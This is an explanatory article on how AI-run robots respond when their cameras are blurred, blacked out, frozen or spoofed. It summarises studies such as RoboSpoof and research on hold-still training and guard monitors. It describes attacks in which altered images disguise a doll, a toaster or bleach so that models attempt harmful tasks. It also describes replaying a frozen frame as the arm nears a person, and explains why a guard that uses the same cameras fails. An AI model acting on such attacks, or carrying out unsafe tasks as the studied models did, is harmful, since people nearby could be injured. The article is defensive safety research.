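S is the hardest quantity to estimate because companies publish little about how their stopped vehicles affect traffic. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo how long its disabled cars had obstructed the streets during the power cut and how many remote operators it had for each car. Waymo's representatives declined to say, according to SFCTA.

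## Whether robots run by learned models stop when their cameras mislead them

An engineer can set an exact rule for when a conventional robot should stop. ArduPilot's developers, for example, made a drone land once two filter scores pass a threshold. A robot run by a learned model may have no such rule. Its designers can add one, or they can rely on the model to decline a task if it looks dangerous or the camera view is too poor to do it.

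Two kinds of model drive these robots. VLA models, which altered images can freeze, produce movements directly. General-purpose models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT can do the same job more slowly, by examining the images, choosing a movement and examining new images. Because VLA models output only movements, they can refuse only by keeping the robot still, while general-purpose models can refuse in words.

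### Blurred images and false ones

Robocurve is a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks, according to *Robocurve*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator. The Russian news article *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes the company's RoboSpoof experiment, in which five models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

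The robot should have refused all five tasks:

- stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll
- lowering an electrical socket on an extension lead into water
- pouring water into a toaster
- mixing bleach with ammonia
- making someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach

The researchers ran 300 trials each with ordinary images, blurred images, and images they had altered to make the task look harmless. The altered images showed apples in place of the doll and the socket, a saucepan in place of the toaster, and ordinary drink labels on the chemicals, while the real objects stayed where they were.

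The models attempted the task in 81 trials (27%) with clear images, 263 (88%) with blurred images and 291 (97%) with altered ones. Gemini 4 Argon attempted it least often with blurred and altered images, in 45% and 85% of its trials respectively. If each model did a fifth of the trials, the other four attempted 236 of their 240 blurred trials and all 240 of their altered ones.

The totals for blurred and altered images are similar, but the failures are very different. A model that receives a blurred image could detect that it can't identify the object under the knife, and so has reason to stop or ask. Most of the models carried on anyway, attempting 85% of the blurred trials in the stabbing task.

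A model that receives a convincing picture of an apple may have nothing to notice. If the picture is exactly what the cameras would record with a real apple on the table, the model has to respond in the same way to both:

chance of stopping for a disguised doll = chance of stopping for a real apple

Suppose a kitchen robot is given 10,000 apples to cut up for every doll disguised as an apple. If the disguise is perfect, the robot can't tell the doll from an apple, so stopping for half of the dolls would mean also stopping for about 5,000 apples per doll. The same reasoning limits how many false sensors a robot can tolerate. The 291 attempts are therefore weak evidence that the models have poor judgement, but good evidence that a robot shouldn't depend on that judgement alone.

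Real forgeries usually have flaws, because an attacker has to alter the images from all three cameras consistently, including the shadows and the moment when the gripper passes in front of the object. Gemini 4 Argon still declined 15% of the altered trials. It may have detected a flaw, or it may be more likely to refuse tasks of this kind.

The percentages measure attempts, so they don't show how often anyone would have been hurt. The researchers used another AI model to determine what counted as an attempt, and did not check where the objects ended up. For safety, the bottles and cups were empty and the socket had no power. An empty bottle is less dangerous than a full one, so some of the 81 attempts with clear images may have been less reckless than they sound.

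RoboSpoof also lacked harmless tasks, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score, as would one that stopped whenever an image was slightly blurry. To choose a model for a kitchen, a designer would also need to know how often it refuses to slice a real apple when the lens is greasy.

At least one of these models can respond sensibly to a missing view. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in six of eight layouts without the overhead view, and in three with only the right wrist camera. In a longer run of one layout, its output described the corkscrew it needed as "not yet visible". It then moved the right arm around to look for the corkscrew and picked it up with the left. The model's general instructions had advised it to use an idle wrist camera when its view was poor, so this ability may depend on that advice.

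### Poor judgement with clear images

The 81 attempts with clear images need a separate explanation, since nobody was interfering with the cameras. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how models respond to unsafe requests in text with how they respond when they control a robot. Its five tasks also involved a doll and a toaster. It concludes that refusal "does not survive robot control".

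*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when the scenarios were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and could act unsafely without recognising it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate in an ordinary home would probably be much lower. But if a model already misreads genuine images, an attacker could mislead it with an imperfect forgery.

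Models also tend not to decline tasks that they can't do. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, a benchmark built from 1,250 photographs of robot workplaces and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out. Some instructions involve an object that isn't there, such as a rubber duck. Others are ambiguous, impossible, contradictory or already fulfilled, such as turning off a monitor that is already off. The correct response is to withhold action and say what is wrong or ask for clarification.

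The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did this for 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot tasks, did so for 16.5%, and better prompts raised its rate to 93.6%. However, the benchmark contains only instructions that a robot should decline, so the higher rate doesn't show whether the model still carries out reasonable ones. The researchers also chose photographs that show the scene clearly, so a model that asks which of two wooden blocks to move might still not ask what a blurred object is.

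### Models that never learned to keep still

Prompts don't work nearly as well on VLA models. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models an empty instruction in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. A robot with no instruction should stay still. All six models started to move in every episode, and five went on to complete a task, such as turning on a stove, in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

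The researchers then began the instruction with a warning not to move without a task, but none of the six models kept still.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces a movement whatever input it receives because of how it learns. Engineers train it to imitate recordings of people doing tasks with the robot. Each recording begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some engineers delete the moments when the arm is stationary because those moments seem useless. The model therefore sees thousands of examples of what to do next but none of waiting.

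Jang and colleagues varied the instruction but not the images. The same gap in the training data probably also explains what happens when a camera fails. Unless someone adds them, a vision-language-action (VLA) model's training data has no examples in which the right response to a bad image is to stop.

### Black images and frozen ones

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied two camera faults in two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T. In a blackout, the model receives a black image. In a freeze, it keeps receiving the last image from before the fault. A blackout is like jamming, while a freeze is more like spoofing because the image is out of date.

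The simulated robot had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. The table shows what happened when the wrist camera failed at the start of an episode. All results are percentages of 150 episodes.

| Model | Wrist camera | Task completed | Sustained force above 100 newtons | A joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Normal | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Black | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
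| π0.5 | Frozen | 0.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| GR00T | Normal | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | Black | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GR00T | Frozen | 0.0 | 28.0 | 82.0 |

Both faults badly hurt task completion, and the difference between them is modest. They differ far more in physical danger. The researchers counted a force of 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, only if it lasted at least a quarter of a second. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 also spent 19.5% of the time touching things it should not have, compared with 1.4% when the image was black.

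Neither model stopped the robot when given a black image. The average size of π0.5's commanded movements fell by only 12%, and GR00T's by 34%. When the robot was already holding an object, a wrist-camera blackout caused π0.5 to drop it in 4.0% of episodes and GR00T in 6.7%, about twice the rate for a frozen image.

A frozen camera image takes a few seconds to become dangerous. In the first second, the models' commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera, because the old image was still nearly right. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the wrist camera froze, the commands had almost no relation to the correct ones. This is probably because the frozen image still shows the gripper short of its target, so the model keeps moving it. The 3DR Solo crashed in a similar way when it kept correcting for a false roll.

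Both models could have detected the freeze, because they also received the arm's position from its joint sensors, and those readings kept changing while the image stayed the same. But the joint readings hardly improved task success when an image froze, and with a frozen wrist camera π0.5 touched wrong objects more often with the readings (19.5% of the time) than without them (12.6%). The readings helped much more during blackouts. Without them, the robot dropped its object more often after the wrist camera went black, with drops rising to 28.7% of episodes for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T. The models had learned to use the joint readings for the task, but not to check the camera.

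Tests on a real arm partly agreed with the simulation. The arm put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with normal images. It succeeded nine times when the scene camera's image was black, five times when that image was frozen, and never when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with a black image, the arm hit something else on the way. The increase in extreme joint positions during freezes did not consistently appear on the real arm, and ten trials per condition are too few to show how large the danger is outside the simulator.

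These faults were artificial, and no attacker chose when they occurred. An attacker who can replace camera frames could replay an old image just as the arm approaches a person. Replacing frames requires access to the data inside the machine.

### Training a robot to carry on without its camera

Suh and colleagues tried to make π0.5 more robust by replacing one camera's image with a black one in 20% of its training examples. They left the rest of each example unchanged, so the model learned to carry on and finish the task without that camera rather than stop.

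It worked fairly well by that measure, and the benefit partly extended to frozen images, which the training had not included. Task success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with the scene camera frozen, and from zero to 30.0% with the wrist camera frozen.

The effect on safety was mixed. In one comparison, the trained robot disturbed other objects in 6.0% of episodes, compared with 25.3%. In another, without joint readings, it exceeded its joint speed limits much less often, but the share of time it spent touching the wrong things rose from 5.9% to 10.0%.

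The researchers also replaced the model's internal representation of the bad image with an average taken from normal training images, which requires no retraining. When the scene camera was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also doubled the share of episodes in which the robot disturbed other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the robot moves less when the image is black and acts more readily when the replacement looks like a valid view, which would mean that the replacement hides the camera fault from the model.

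Engineers can also train a model on deliberate attacks, a method called adversarial training. Lu and colleagues used it in *Phantom Menace* (2025), cited in *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), to make VLA models more robust to physical attacks on their sensors. It suits attacks that degrade an image but leave some accurate information in it, because the model can learn to rely on that information. But it can't teach a model to distinguish a real apple from a picture that looks identical to the camera.

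### Training a robot to hold still

The alternative is to teach the model how to stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues developed a method called SAFI in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) for tasks that the robot must not carry out, such as putting a particular bottle on a rack. They took recordings of the prohibited task and replaced the arm movements with a command to hold still. They kept the gripper command from the start of each short sequence, so that a gripper holding the bottle doesn't drop it.

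Training reduces the sum of two errors:

total error = error in holding still + error in permitted tasks

Both parts are necessary. The model completed the prohibited task at least 99.7% of the time when the researchers left out the first part, and its success rate on permitted tasks fell to zero when they left out the second.

To test the method, the original model began the prohibited task and a retrained model took over partway through. Some retrained models that would never have started the task still finished it. The table compares several kinds of training, with results given as percentages of episodes.

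| Training | Prohibited task completed | Object dropped or similar incident | Commands reached the controller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Penalise the prohibited movements | 12.2 | 16.3 | 100.0 |
| Return to the starting position | 11.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Hold still (SAFI) | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The second row shows the risk of penalising prohibited movements without training the model to do something else instead. The prohibited task usually remained unfinished, but the robot did not stop, and the model's commands hit the controller's limits in every episode. With SAFI, the held object ended up an average of 3.1 centimetres from where it had been at the handover. The model still completed 96.9% of permitted tasks in one set and 93.1% in another.

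The researchers ran all the experiments in simulation, with one VLA model and one training run for each result. They included only tasks for which a simple scripted hold had already proved safe. Holding still can be unsafe, for example when an arm is pressing on someone's hand, and the researchers acknowledge that a robot might instead need to put down an unstable object or move away from something it is touching.

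SAFI supplies a safe response, but the model still needs to recognise when to use it. In most of the tests, the cameras worked normally and the instruction named the prohibited task, so the model could recognise it from the instruction. If the danger is visible only in the image, as with the doll under the knife, a blurred or altered image could keep the model from starting the safe response.

The same method could pair blurred and black images with a command to hold still, though Liu and colleagues didn't try this. Frozen images would be harder to handle because each one looks normal by itself, so the model would have to compare it with earlier images or with the joint readings.

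Such training might also fail in situations it didn't include. Jang and colleagues trained GR00T to hold still when its instruction was empty, vague or meaningless. The model no longer completed tasks in response to those inputs, but only one of three training runs produced a model that reliably kept the arm still. The model also still started to move when the instruction was clear but impossible, which the training hadn't covered. Similarly, a model trained to stop when its camera image is blurred might keep moving when there is glare.

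Jang and colleagues had more success with a check that decides whether the robot may start. The check has the model generate two sets of movements, one for the actual instruction and one for an empty one, and keeps the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked on five of the six models for inputs that didn't describe a task. The model doesn't need to have learned how to stop, because separate software holds the arm.

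### Checking the image outside the model

Separate software can also check for bad images, and the faults that most of the models did not respond to are the easiest to detect. A black image is trivial to detect, and blur is nearly as easy because it spreads out sharp edges. Suppose the brightness at the edge of a knife jumps from 20 to 220 between neighbouring pixels. If blur spreads that change evenly over ten pixels, the largest difference between neighbours falls from 200 to 20. A short program can measure this difference and stop the arm without identifying any objects.

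A fixed threshold would sometimes be wrong because a plain white table has few edges even in a sharp image. The program would do better to compare each image with earlier ones from the same camera. An attacker who knew the threshold could also keep the blur just below it, so the designer would have to set the threshold where the model starts to make mistakes, which requires tests at many levels of blur.

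To detect a frozen camera image, a robot has to compare it with the arm's joint readings. ActFovea, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses these readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should be moving. It compares this prediction with the actual image, and also checks the image's timestamp and its similarity to earlier images. The system can repair some faults, slow the arm or stop it. It stopped the robot in time in every simulated trial with frozen images.

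An unchanging image may mean that the camera has frozen or that the arm has paused. Comparing the image with the arm's motion can distinguish the two only once the arm moves. A robot whose camera froze during a pause will therefore move slightly before it can detect the fault, so its first movement after a pause should be slow.

ActFovea can also remove a translucent pattern that covers part of the image. Each pixel the camera reports is then a mixture:

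reported brightness = (1 − α) × real brightness + α × pattern brightness

Here α is the opacity of the pattern, from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid. If the software can estimate the pattern and its opacity, it can work backwards:

real brightness = (reported brightness − α × pattern brightness) / (1 − α)

For example, a real brightness of 100 under a pattern of brightness 200 with an opacity of 0.4 gives a reported brightness of 140. Subtracting the pattern's contribution of 80 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the original 100. With a solid pattern, α is 1, so the image contains no information about what is underneath and the calculation would divide by zero.

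This repair raised the robot's success rate under such patterns from 49.3% to 90.3%. For comparison, the method needs a clean image taken before the pattern appeared. The researchers always provided one, but the method would have none if the pattern was already there when the robot was switched on.

None of these checks would be likely to detect RoboSpoof's altered images. The images were sharp and up to date, and they showed everything accurately, including the arm's position, except the object under the knife.

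### Guards that use the same camera

Some researchers propose using a second learned model as a guard that monitors the robot and stops it if something looks unsafe. *WAtcher* (2026) includes a 300-question test of such guards. Each question gives the guard the current camera views, the robot's joint positions and a short sequence of planned movements, and the guard must predict whether the movements will cause an accident, such as a collision or a dropped object.

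A guard of this kind could prevent many ordinary mistakes, as long as it recognises them. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests guards on 1,200 scenarios shown from a robot's point of view and labelled every half second. A good guard has to react to real danger and ignore activity that only looks alarming, because people would soon switch off a guard that stopped the robot whenever someone picked up a kitchen knife. In these tests, vision-language models missed certain hazards, and misleading visual cues could sway them.

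Even a much better guard would have a common-cause failure if it used the robot's own cameras. Suppose a guard misses 10% of dangerous actions when the images are clear. The models in RoboSpoof attempted 27% of the tasks with clear images, so if the guard's mistakes were independent of theirs, a dangerous attempt would get through in 2.7% of trials:

0.27 × 0.10 = 0.027

The models attempted 97% of the tasks when given altered images. A guard that receives the same altered image, such as a convincing picture of an apple, would allow nearly all of those attempts. Improving the guard's image recognition would not help, because it would already correctly identify what the image shows.

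The guard's other inputs are harder to falsify through the camera. Software can use the joint positions and planned movements alone to calculate that the robot's two arms are about to hit each other, but it can't use them to identify the object on the table as a doll.

A guard with its own camera and wiring helps because an attacker who can alter only the robot's images would leave the guard's intact. But someone can also change what is in front of the cameras, for example by putting a false label on a bottle, and that would mislead both the robot and the guard. A different kind of sensor can sometimes expose the deception. If the cameras show an apple, which weighs perhaps 200 grams, but a scale under the chopping board reads 1 kilogram, the robot should put the knife down and ask someone to look.

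A scale wouldn't distinguish a bottle of bleach from a similar bottle of juice. For that task, the designer needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model, and the simplest is to store the bleach where the robot can't reach it.
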